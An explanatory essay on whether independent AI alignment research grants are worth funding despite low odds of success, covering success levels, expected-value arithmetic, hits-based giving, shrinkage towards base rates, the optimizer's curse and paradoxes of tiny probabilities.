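# How often alignment projects succeed, and whether poor odds justify funding them when the alternatives look no better

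## What counts as success, and what a funder has to decide

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and keep doing it as they become more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that these systems should not cause damage along the way, and that people should still be able to supervise and correct them. Much of this research is done in AI companies, universities and specialised institutes. Some is done in independent projects, in which one person or a small team works outside any AI company or large institute, on a grant that usually lasts months rather than years.

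Funders of independent projects expect most of them to disappoint. When EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker, launched a fund for early-stage AI work in August 2026, it warned donors that most of the grants would return little or nothing. Whether such projects are worth funding depends on what "little or nothing" means and on what else the money could pay for.

### Independent projects and the people who pay for them

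The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants in the field from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, published short descriptions of the projects it supported. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists several six-month grants for interpretability, which examines what happens inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Four of them were for $28,325, $35,000, $48,084 and $75,000. Several recipients had just finished MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. They promised a conference paper, open-source software or a series of blog posts.

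*Building Interpretable Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers ask for funding in public, sets out a budget of $110,000 for a year. Most of that is an $85,000 stipend for the researcher's living costs, and the rest covers health insurance, relocation, a laptop, two conference trips and a contingency. The applicant would start with $55,000 for the first six months. MIT would host the work and supply the computing, which a fully independent researcher has to find elsewhere. OpenAI's *Advancing Independent Research AI Alignment* says that research needing the most advanced models and a great deal of computing is often hard to do independently.

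The largest funders seldom take proposals of this size from people they don't know. Coefficient Giving, the biggest, usually finds its grantees through its own research. It gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Government and foundation programmes tend to make bigger awards. AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered up to £1 million, and Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, offered $300,000 to $1 million in its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

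An individual who needs tens of thousands of dollars is more likely to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, whose grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000. Another route is regranting, where a donor gives individuals a budget to grant as they judge best. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 such people, each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to spend. Total funding is growing quickly in 2026, but paying individuals remains awkward. The Long-Term Future Fund's departing management says in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grants to individuals were among those that caused legal complications for the charity housing the fund.

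### Four levels of success

One hypothetical project serves as the example throughout. A researcher who recently finished a mentoring programme asks for $60,000 to spend six months on independent interpretability research. The researcher plans to test whether a particular way of reading a language model's internal activity can reveal that the model is about to mislead its user, and then publish a paper and the code.

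Nobody can estimate a project's chance of success without first defining success. There are at least four possible definitions, each harder to meet than the one before.

1. The work is delivered.
2. Other researchers use it.
3. It changes how AI systems are built or governed.
4. It lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Delivery is the easiest kind of success to check. The Long-Term Future Fund once paid $1,500 for computing time so that a researcher new to technical work could test how well models generalise from instructions, and Zhang and colleagues report that the paper and benchmark came out. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 Now More Than Ever* gives an example of use by other researchers. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 in 2023 for six months of independent work and used it to release SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability. Manifund describes the tools he helped to produce as widely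 used in the field. It chose the example from its best grants while raising money for more, so the example shows that this kind of success happens but not how often.

Some applicants aim directly at changing practice. One $10,000 grant on the Long-Term Future Fund's list paid for a year of computing to develop a training technique, in the hope that OpenAI or Anthropic would use it in their next large training run. If a company had done so, at least that company would have known. But even a technique used in every major training run might not reduce the risk of catastrophe. A reduction in that risk is much harder to observe than adoption, because it would require comparing this world with one in which the project never took place.

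For the $60,000 project, a funder might put the chance of delivery at 70%, the chance that other researchers use the work at 20%, and the chance that it changes how anyone builds AI systems at 0.3%. These figures, like all the others for this project, are illustrative. Two people can agree on all three, yet one can call the project a good bet and the other a near-certain failure because they count different outcomes as success. Similarly, a funder's report that most grantees finish their work is consistent with EA Funds' warning about grants that return little or nothing.

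People can disagree about the level a project reached even after it is finished. The Long-Term Future Fund supported several independent researchers working on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a sparse set of features that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar research at about the same time. Linchuan Zhang, the fund report's main author, thought both groups' work was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety saw a draft of the report and objected strongly, saying that Anthropic had produced enough evidence to make the method worth extending but the independent researchers had not. Zhang found the objection plausible but was not fully convinced, and admitted to lacking the technical expertise to settle it.

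### When a negative result is a success

Researchers later found problems with sparse autoencoders, and how they found them matters for how a funder should score a project. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the method did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from those in the training data. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained directly on the network's internal activity. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple alternatives could match the method on several tasks where it had looked promising. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

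DeepMind's project on sparse autoencoders set out to find whether the technique was worthwhile, and by that measure it succeeded, because the team cut back its basic research on the method in response. The project would count as a failure if its goal had been to build a better detector of harmful prompts. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a broader move by the same team, away from the complete reverse-engineering of models and towards work that researchers can test on today's systems. A negative result that redirects a whole team's research time has reached the level of use by other researchers.

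A negative result is worth paying for only if someone would otherwise probably have spent time on the approach, and the test was good enough for the failure to be evidence against the approach itself. Many negative results don't meet both conditions. Suppose the researcher in the $60,000 project tries the detection method on several models and a trivial baseline beats it every time. Others considering the method can now drop it. If instead the six months run out before the code works, nobody has learned anything about the method.

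The researcher also has to publish. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, by boristhebrave (2025), describes unsuccessful projects from a sabbatical, though many people don't write theirs up. CoARA, a coalition for the reform of research assessment, encourages funders to credit such work, and its *Evaluating negative and null results* (2026) presents this as a shift of attention from outcomes to the research process. Funders could take this advice too generously, since almost any applicant can claim that failure would be informative. The MIT applicant makes the claim in a form that a funder can check. If an explanation of some mechanism inside a model is right, then replacing the mechanism with an explicit version of what it supposedly does should preserve the model's behaviour, and repeated failure would mean that the explanation was incomplete. A funder can then ask which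 researchers rely on such explanations and would change course if the replacements failed.

### From odds to a decision

A figure such as 20% usually starts from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. Suppose the funder finds 50 earlier six-month interpretability grants, and other researchers used the results of 10. The base rate is 20%. The 50 grants are the reference class, the set of past cases that the funder chose as comparable, and a different choice can give a different number. If 12 of the 50 grants went to people on their first independent project, and other researchers used the results of one of those 12, the base rate for first-timers is about 8%.

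The probability that a project will succeed doesn't measure how much its success would matter. Thomas Larsen, an evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, considered the two separately when he assessed a four-person team that wanted $167,480 to study how to detect dishonesty in AI systems. In the fund's report for 2022 and early 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), he asks whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed. He expected even a good outcome to bring only slightly better monitoring, thought the team's ideas were reasonable, and supported the grant. Expected value combines the two answers by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

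The value in question has to be the grant's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference it makes. Larsen worked through this for Joseph Bloom, who had also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. Without the grant, Bloom would look for money elsewhere, and failing that, for an engineering job at an AI safety organisation. Larsen thought such a job was generally more productive than independent research and encouraged him to apply, but Bloom would probably not get one because the competition was stiff. So the grant would probably fund research that would not otherwise happen. For the $60,000 project, if another funder would certainly have paid, the first funder's money adds no research and only frees the other funder's $60,000 for something else.

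Grants can also do harm. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $40,000 to turn research on steering language models into an academic publication, and its managers worried that better steering might make AI systems more commercially attractive and speed up their development. Zhang and colleagues say they often found such cases hard to judge. A detector of misleading answers could have a similar side effect if companies used it mainly to make their products easier to sell.

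Put together, these pieces give the basic rule. Fund the project if

(probability of success × value of success − expected harm) ÷ cost ≥ funding bar.

The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar the funder will accept. With four levels of success, the first term becomes a sum over the levels. Here is the sum for the $60,000 project. Each value is the extra amount the funder would pay to be certain of reaching that level instead of the one below.

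| Level of success | Chance | Added value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is delivered | 70% | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Other researchers use it | 20% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| It changes how AI systems are built or governed | 0.3% | $10 million | $30,000 |
| It lowers the risk of catastrophe | 0.01% | $100 million | $10,000 |

The total is $87,000. If the funder puts the expected harm at $3,000, the project offers $84,000 of expected value for $60,000, or $1.40 per dollar. Almost half of the $87,000 comes from the two outcomes that almost certainly won't happen. If the chance of changing practice is 0.1% instead of 0.3%, the expected value drops to about $1.07 per dollar, and the funder probably couldn't find evidence about a six-month project that would distinguish between those two chances.

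Whether $1.40 is enough depends on the bar, which reflects the funder's circumstances as well as its judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available to its field. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. The bar peaked around September 2023 and then came down, though the fund became stricter about one kind of interpretability work because other funders and employers had taken an interest in it.

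In principle, a funder should set the bar by the outside option, which is the best use of the money other than the projects being compared. That might be a place on a training programme, a larger grant to an established institute, or saving the money for next year's applicants. If the outside option returns $1.20 per dollar, the $60,000 project clears the bar if it returns $1.40 per dollar but not if it returns $1.07.

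Now suppose the funder has many such proposals, and after careful reading they all look about as unlikely to succeed as this one. The established alternatives look no better. An applicant might argue that a low chance of success is then no reason to refuse, since everything else on offer has a low chance too. A sceptic might reply that having only bad bets is a reason to keep the money. Does the fact that every available project has about the same poor odds support funding them, count against it, or do neither?

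## The view that a few successes pay for many failures

Grantmakers who practice hits-based giving accept poor odds because they think a few very large successes can make up for all the failures. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He wrote that the organization was willing to fund work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He also suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail.

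Karnofsky illustrates the idea with two hypothetical $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents an expected 500 deaths, at $2,000 per death, and he regards them as equally promising.

The two kinds of grant would still feel very different to the funder. Twenty of the certain grants would prevent exactly 10,000 deaths. Twenty of the risky ones would also prevent 10,000 on average, but if their outcomes are independent, there is a 12% chance that all twenty fail.

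The example gives a funder only a reason not to mind the risk. To prefer risky grants, the funder also has to believe that they tend to offer more value per dollar.

### Why long shots might be worth more

Karnofsky begins with historical cases, which he chose for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research into farming in poor countries, and many people believe this set off the Green Revolution, which they credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors funded decades of legal work whose success nobody could predict, and that work changed the American legal profession.

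At $2,000 per death prevented, saving a billion people would justify spending $2 trillion, enough for two million failed grants of $1 million. If the foundation deserves only 1% of the credit, its success would still justify 20,000 such failures. But the history doesn't show how many failures there were. Karnofsky concedes there may be some survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy by its successes because the failures are forgotten. He replies that the donors in his examples were already among the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues, so he didn't pick them from a huge crowd. That reduces the concern for famous donors and large programmes, but it is little evidence about six-month grants to newcomers.

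Karnofsky also thinks that philanthropists are unusually free to take risks. Governments have more money but answer to voters, and companies have to make a profit. A foundation can support an idea that sounds odd or will take decades to work. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the organisation's current statement of the approach, adds that ideas with strong evidence and obvious appeal probably have enough funding already, so a donor who insists on them will often duplicate what others are doing. But a project may also lack funders because several of them judged it weak. Karnofsky recognised this danger and advised funders to find out what others had declined and why.

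Demanding strong evidence tends to rule out early work, because somebody usually has to pay for that work before the evidence exists. Demanding consensus also has a drawback. Karnofsky thought a compromise among many people, though usually easy to defend, was unlikely to produce an extraordinary grant. He wanted the best-informed member of staff to shape each programme. He judged rules of ordinary prudence by whether they would discourage the biggest successes imaginable, and on that basis he rejected deferring to experts, avoiding controversy and expecting to justify every grant fully in writing. He also declined to put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, since a funder's friends may be the people whose ideas it values most.

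These rules also protect donors from bad funders. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders would often think his organisation was overconfident and underinformed, and that they might sometimes be right.

He compares this to venture capital, drawing on Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, which buys small stakes in many very young companies. In *Black Swan Farming*, Graham (2012) estimated that two companies, Dropbox and Airbnb, made up about three quarters of the value of everything Y Combinator had funded. If a big winner returns 10,000 times the investment, Y Combinator can still make ten times its money when, for each winner, it backs a thousand companies that return nothing.

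Graham also observes that the chance of succeeding on a huge scale isn't a fixed fraction of the chance of succeeding at all. Suppose a second applicant wants the same $60,000 as the interpretability project, but for a stranger idea. The funder puts her chance of delivering the work at 40% instead of 70%, and the chance that other researchers use it at 12% instead of 20%. But it doubles the chances of the two largest outcomes, to 0.6% for changing how AI systems are built and 0.02% for lowering the risk of catastrophe. With the same values as before, her project is worth $108,000 before subtracting any harm, compared with $87,000 for the first, so a funder that picked the applicant more likely to finish would pick the less valuable project.

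The funder would still need some reason to double those chances. Graham warns that most ideas that seem bad are bad, and says Y Combinator has to wait about two years to learn whether it has picked a big winner. A funder of alignment research may never learn whether a project lowered the risk of catastrophe.

### Choosing among long shots

Karnofsky believed that some long shots were much more promising than others. He wanted to fund those where a trusted specialist was excited about someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciated. The specialist could easily imagine it having a massive impact, and had already thought about the objections when a colleague raised them. Before getting excited, the specialist would have considered how important the problem was, how much attention others gave it and whether anyone could make progress on it. They would also have considered how much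 good the project could do at best and how much damage at worst.

This view only partly supports an applicant who argues that every other proposal has poor odds too. Karnofsky would agree that a low chance of success is no reason to refuse funding. But a specialist who reads fifty interpretability proposals and finds them all equally unexciting hasn't found the exciting one he was looking for. The funder could still support some of them if the average proposal's expected value cleared its funding bar, but the poor odds of the alternatives wouldn't be a reason to do so.

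### What has changed since 2016

Coefficient Giving still uses the example of 500 and 5,000 deaths almost word for word, still expects a few successes to do a disproportionate share of the good, and still doesn't require consensus. But alongside the example, it now says it suspects its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", and warns that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides. It concludes that uncertainty can be a practical reason to favour a safer grant even when a riskier one looks better in theory.

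Karnofsky had also warned about overconfidence, but mostly as a reason to study a subject carefully and be open about doubts. The newer warning can change which grant the funder chooses. If the risky grant's true chance of success is 7% instead of 10%, it prevents an expected 350 deaths. A funder who regularly overestimates by that much should treat a risky grant as equal to a certain one only if it looks about 43% better. Picking the best-looking proposal from a long list makes the problem worse, because errors in a proposal's favour help it reach the top (the optimiser's curse).

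Coefficient Giving also expects less extreme results than Karnofsky described in 2016, when he wrote of backing many failures for each success. It now expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as it predicted, and a few to do far better. It won't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like, and it looks for people with strong track records because it has found that past performance predicts future results. Its staff forecast the odds of success and check the forecasts later. The $60,000 applicant could meet the demand for a clear goal, since success would mean that the detection method beats simple alternatives. However, a researcher fresh from a mentoring programme has much less of a track record.

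The current statement can also cite the organisation's own grants. It began supporting David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, seven years before he won a Nobel Prize, and it paid for campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Other grants have been disappointing. Its funding for gene drives against malaria hasn't yet saved lives, and governments never authorised most of the pandemic spending that its grantees advocated. These examples show that both kinds of outcome occur, but they don't give a success rate.

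### Why a low success rate may reflect a large prize

In *Starting a company is like chewing glass*, Anneal treats the low success rate of Y Combinator's companies as a sign of great difficulty. Anneal takes that rate to be 5%, where success means reaching a value of $1 billion, and argues that building an AI safety lab is much harder. *Startup Success Rates Are So Low Because the Rewards Are So Large*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that investors keep adding companies until the success rate is low.

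Y Combinator pays $125,000 for 7% of a company, and 7% of $1 billion is $70 million. If half of its companies reached that value, each investment would return $35 million on average, or 280 times its cost. Anyone with access to such returns would invest in far more companies. Competition among investors would then push up share prices, and the success rate would fall because the extra companies would be weaker than the ones already chosen. At a 5% success rate, the average return is still 28 times the cost, so investors have reason to continue. Similarly, people leave ordinary jobs to start companies until the chance of building a billion-dollar one is too low to attract more founders.

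In equilibrium, the last company funded returns no more than the investors could earn elsewhere. Y Combinator's growth is consistent with this. Its batches have grown from 8 companies to 260, and *A New Standard Deal* (Ralston, 2020) announced terms intended to help it fund as many as 3,000 more. But if the argument is right, the success rate should have fallen as the batches grew, and growth figures alone can't confirm that.

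The return of 28 times is a rough figure. Later investors dilute Y Combinator's stake, perhaps to 17% of its original size by the time a company is worth $1 billion, which would reduce the return to just under 5 times. Companies worth far more than $1 billion raise the return. Y Combinator also now invests another $375,000 in each company for additional shares.

The average return can be this high in equilibrium because the average company can be a much better bet than the last one funded. A $125,000 stake that might become worth $70 million breaks even if the chance of success is one in 560. A batch could have an average success rate of 5% even if its weakest company had a chance close to one in 560. So a low success rate doesn't mean that the typical project is barely worth funding.

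The same reasoning applies to a grant with one kind of success:

lowest acceptable chance of success = funding bar × cost ÷ value of success.

If a funder requires $1.20 of value per dollar spent, a $60,000 project whose success would be worth $10 million must have at least a 0.72% chance of succeeding. If success would be worth $100 million, the minimum is 0.072%. Difficulty isn't part of this formula, but it affects how many projects meet the threshold. A reader of *Startup Success Rates Are So Low Because the Rewards Are So Large* similarly argued that the additional companies fail partly because building a valuable company is hard, and the post's author agreed.

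### When no price reports success

Start-up investors eventually find out what their shares are worth. Those who overestimate that value lose money and have less to invest next time. A funder of alignment research gets no such correction. Suppose it values success at $100 million when the true value is $10 million. It will accept projects with as little as a 0.072% chance of success, and the least promising of them will return $0.12 per dollar instead of the intended $1.20. Nearly all its projects will fail, but that would also be true if it had valued success correctly. Donors therefore can't tell from the failure rate whether the funder has overestimated the value of success.

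A market with many independent investors has some protection against one investor's error. AI safety has much less of this protection. Coefficient Giving accounts for over 70% of 2025 giving on Manifund's rough list of funders, so a mistake in its estimate of the prize could affect most of the field.

The equilibrium argument also assumes that funders keep adding money until the last project funded is only just worth its cost. The recent growth in spending looks like a move in that direction. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. But it says staff time is its main constraint, and it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones.

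Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when Coefficient Giving hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Some organisations that could use more money well have to wait because nobody has time to investigate them. The success rate therefore depends partly on which proposals someone has time to read. Small projects probably suffer most, since investigating a $60,000 grant takes a lot of staff time for each dollar granted.

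### When a funder can ignore risk

Most people would take a certain $500,000 over a 10% chance of $5 million, because the first half-million would change their lives more than the tenth. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. The value of helping others doesn't diminish in the same way. Tomasik (2013) points out that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times as pleased. An altruistic funder can therefore be roughly risk-neutral, choosing the option with the highest expected value even if its possible outcomes vary widely.

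Someone might still choose the grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths just because they dislike risk. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Risk aversion* distinguishes this attitude from diminishing returns and describes it as irrational under a variety of assumptions, but also cites the philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 defense of it. A funder who agrees with Buchak can accept Karnofsky's arithmetic and still reject his claim that the two grants are equally promising.

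Even a risk-neutral funder has to ask whether ten times as much money does ten times as much good. Tomasik thinks this is roughly true of modest donations to a large charity. It isn't true of a small new charity, because the first donations determine whether the work happens. He guesses that $1 billion would be worth only about 300 to 500 times as much to him as $1 million, because he would struggle to find enough good projects.

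Even small donors face this problem. Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, notes that when one donor's investments lose money, other donors' investments usually do too. The problem's severity therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish for the cause as a whole. In a discussion of *Against much financial risk tolerance*, an essay about how philanthropists should invest, one critic argued that returns diminish slowly because there is always another person to help, though the critic was thinking mostly of global poverty and health.

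That reply fits alignment research less well, because successes can overlap. When Anthropic and independent researchers both worked on sparse autoencoders, each group probably added less than it would have alone. If a funder backs twenty versions of one idea, adding up their separate expected values will overstate what they are worth together. Spreading the money across different ideas helps. Tomasik gives the example of two altruists choosing between start-ups that each have a 3% chance of success. If one big win would give them most of what they need, they should join different companies, which raises the chance of at least one win to almost 6%.

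A small fund also has to stay open long enough to have a success. Suppose it spends $3 million on 50 projects like the $60,000 one, each with an independent 0.3% chance of changing how AI systems are built. The chance that at least one succeeds is 14%. Raising that chance to 90% would take 767 projects and $46 million. A risk-neutral donor would value each dollar equally at either scale, but a fund that depends on new donations every year may have to close before any project succeeds.

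Tomasik sees another benefit in supporting many small projects, because the funder learns what works and can direct later money accordingly. This could justify a grant that would otherwise fall slightly short of the bar. But the funder can learn only from results it sees in time to use them. For the $60,000 project, those results are whether the researcher delivers the work and whether other researchers use it. The two larger outcomes are so rare that the funder would probably learn nothing about their odds, even from 50 such grants.

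## The view that poor or unproven odds should count against a project

Someone can accept that a rare success would make up for many failures and still reject most long shots, because the funder may have overestimated the project or left out harms to other people. Holden Karnofsky, who defended hits-based giving in a 2016 essay, had argued for caution in 2011.

### Pulling estimates towards the base rate

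Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote its *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011) in response to donors who multiply several rough guesses together and act on the large expected value they get. These donors argue that their guesses are as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thinks that even if that is true, they should trust a rough estimate less than a careful one.

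He compares a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would choose the one with 200 reviews. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, applied the same caution through a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews would score 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

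A funder can treat proposals in the same way. It starts with a prior, meaning what it would expect of a project before estimating that project's value. The average result of comparable past projects is an obvious choice. It then moves from the prior towards the estimate, but only part of the way. If the true values of projects and the errors in the estimates both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the rule is:

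adjusted value = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = (spread of true values)² ÷ ((spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²)

Each spread is a standard deviation, the typical distance of results from their average. The rule averages the prior and the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

Suppose a funder estimates that the $60,000 interpretability project will return $1.40 per dollar, while comparable projects have returned $0.90 on average. The errors in the funder's estimates have a standard deviation of $0.50. The right adjustment to the estimate depends on how much projects' true returns differ.

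| Spread of true values | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 4% | $0.92 |
| $0.50 | 50% | $1.15 |
| $1.00 | 80% | $1.30 |

If projects hardly differ, this one's apparent lead of 50 cents over the average shrinks to 2 cents. A funder who believes that all proposals are about equally unpromising should therefore give little weight to one that seems to stand out. With a funding bar of $1.20, the project qualifies only if the true differences between projects are large.

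More evidence can reduce the discount. Karnofsky gives extra weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If four people estimate the project's value and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has an error of only $0.25. In the middle row of the table, the adjusted value would then rise from $1.15 to $1.30. But four people who rely on the same enthusiastic reference from a mentor will tend to make the same mistake, and averaging won't remove it.

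The philosopher Toby Ord, replying for the charity Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but said this was an objection to calculating expected value badly and that donors should still choose the option with the highest expected value. He would also adjust an estimate upwards if it started below the average. If comparable projects return $1.30 on average and differ by only $0.10, a proposal that looks like $1.00 should go up to $1.29, which clears the bar. The adjustment therefore makes an unproven project look like the average one, which counts against it only if the average is poor.

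Nobody knows the average for alignment projects with much confidence, and Karnofsky concedes that people can argue about which past cases to use. He would rather state an intuition openly than put weak numbers into a formula. Another reader, David Barry, showed how much the estimate depends on the assumed spread in costs. Suppose a charity that saves a life for $100 is among the best 5% of its kind. If costs across the middle 95% of such charities vary by a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they vary by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost is about $4,500.

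Ord had a further objection, which matters more for hits-based giving: some things follow neither a normal nor a lognormal distribution. Suppose one project in 500 returns $500 per dollar and the rest return nothing, so the average return is $1.00 per dollar. Suppose also that specialists are 20 times as likely to get excited about the exceptional project as about an ordinary one. A project that excites a specialist then has about a 4% chance of being exceptional. It will almost certainly fail, but its expected value is about $19 per dollar. The base rate keeps the odds of success low, but there is still a case for the grant. This result depends on the factor of 20, though, and a funder can't simply assume that its specialists are that perceptive.

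### Why the best-looking project disappoints

A funder that picks the proposals with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated, even if its errors average zero across all the proposals it reads. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse*.

A hypothetical funder estimates the returns of ten projects, each of which would return exactly $1.00 per dollar. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 s too high. If s is $0.40, the top project appears to return $1.62 per dollar on average, although it would actually return $1.00. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that puts the average overestimate at 0.85 s for three projects and about 2 s for thirty. Reading more proposals therefore makes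 the top one look better even when the proposals are no better.

The error can also make a funder support projects it should reject. With a bar of $1.20, none of the ten deserves a grant, but each has a 31% chance of appearing to clear the bar, and there is a 97.5% chance that at least one will. A funder that supports every project that appears to clear the bar, instead of only the winner, has the same problem. The projects it accepts appear to return an average of $1.46.

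The optimizer's curse weakens as the true differences between projects grow. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three projects whose true values were evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbours was s, the funder chose the best project 73% of the time and overestimated the chosen one by 0.54 s. When the gap was three times as large, the funder chose correctly 98% of the time and overestimated by only 0.07 s. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had understated the first overestimate as 0.22 s.

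When all the projects are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the funder picks. The danger is that it funds one at all when it could do better by spending the money elsewhere.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates towards a prior, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". If the funder knows that all ten projects have the same true value of $1.00, it should ignore the differences between its estimates. But readers of Muehlhauser's post asked where the prior should come from in less artificial cases, and the post doesn't answer that. One of them also noted that the adjustment usually doesn't change the ranking. If every estimate is equally unreliable, the project that looked best still does, but with a lower expected value.

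The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. One reader imagined ten boxes of gold coins. The first is reliably labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be off by up to 19. When the reader drew those errors at random, the highest label was 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50. Similarly, a speculative project that tops a long list can look better than an established training programme without being better. If the established alternative is just as hard to judge, and the funder chose it from an equally long list, both estimates need a similar discount.

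Avoiding explicit calculations doesn't solve the problem. The website Coverage Critic (2019) describes a donor who compares research groups informally but still faces uncertainty and possible bias while searching for the best option. A funder can, however, ask someone who hasn't seen the original estimate for its favourite to make a new one from different evidence. There is no particular reason to expect the new estimate to be too high.

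### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Some people would refuse to fund a long shot even if they knew its exact odds. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to turn this reaction into a consistent rule.

In one thought experiment, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is good for 100 years, and its chance of working is 0.1% lower again. Each trade seems worth making because it multiplies the prize by ten while barely lowering the probability of getting it. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, and the person dies that night.

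Every theory of value must treat such trades in one of three ways. On a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain benefit. On a timid theory, a slightly less likely prize is sometimes not worth taking, however much bigger it is. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three hard to accept. Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

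Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas object that the answer then depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who lists them separately would ignore even a 50% chance of ten happy years. Ignoring the extreme ends of the range of outcomes avoids this problem but is still timid. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the proposal either brings back the reckless choices or produces circular preferences.

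Timidity also has odd results. Beckstead and Thomas describe a machine that has a 10% chance of running and saves 1,000 lives if it does. A new version saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time it runs, and malfunctions the other 1%, saving only 999. That looks like a clear improvement. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves an astronomical number of lives 99% of the time it runs and nobody the rest of the time. On a timid theory, the original can still be better, because the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%.

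In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death or on research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Choosing the research seems wrong to him too, but he distrusts that intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

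He also thinks that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences. One is that the right choice today could depend on events nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. If there is a limit to how valuable the world can be, for instance, the value of helping someone now depends on how much good has already happened.

Karnofsky's approach avoids some of these cases by doubting the estimate. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to do enormous harm if refused. Value is measured on a scale where ordinary actions average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If the claimed value of paying is X, and the error in that claim also has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 counts for about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 for about 0.001, so exaggeration makes the claim weaker. Ord rejected this use of the formula too, because he thinks the normal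 and log-normal distributions are wrong for such extreme cases. The formula also can't help with the devil's tickets, because their odds are known.

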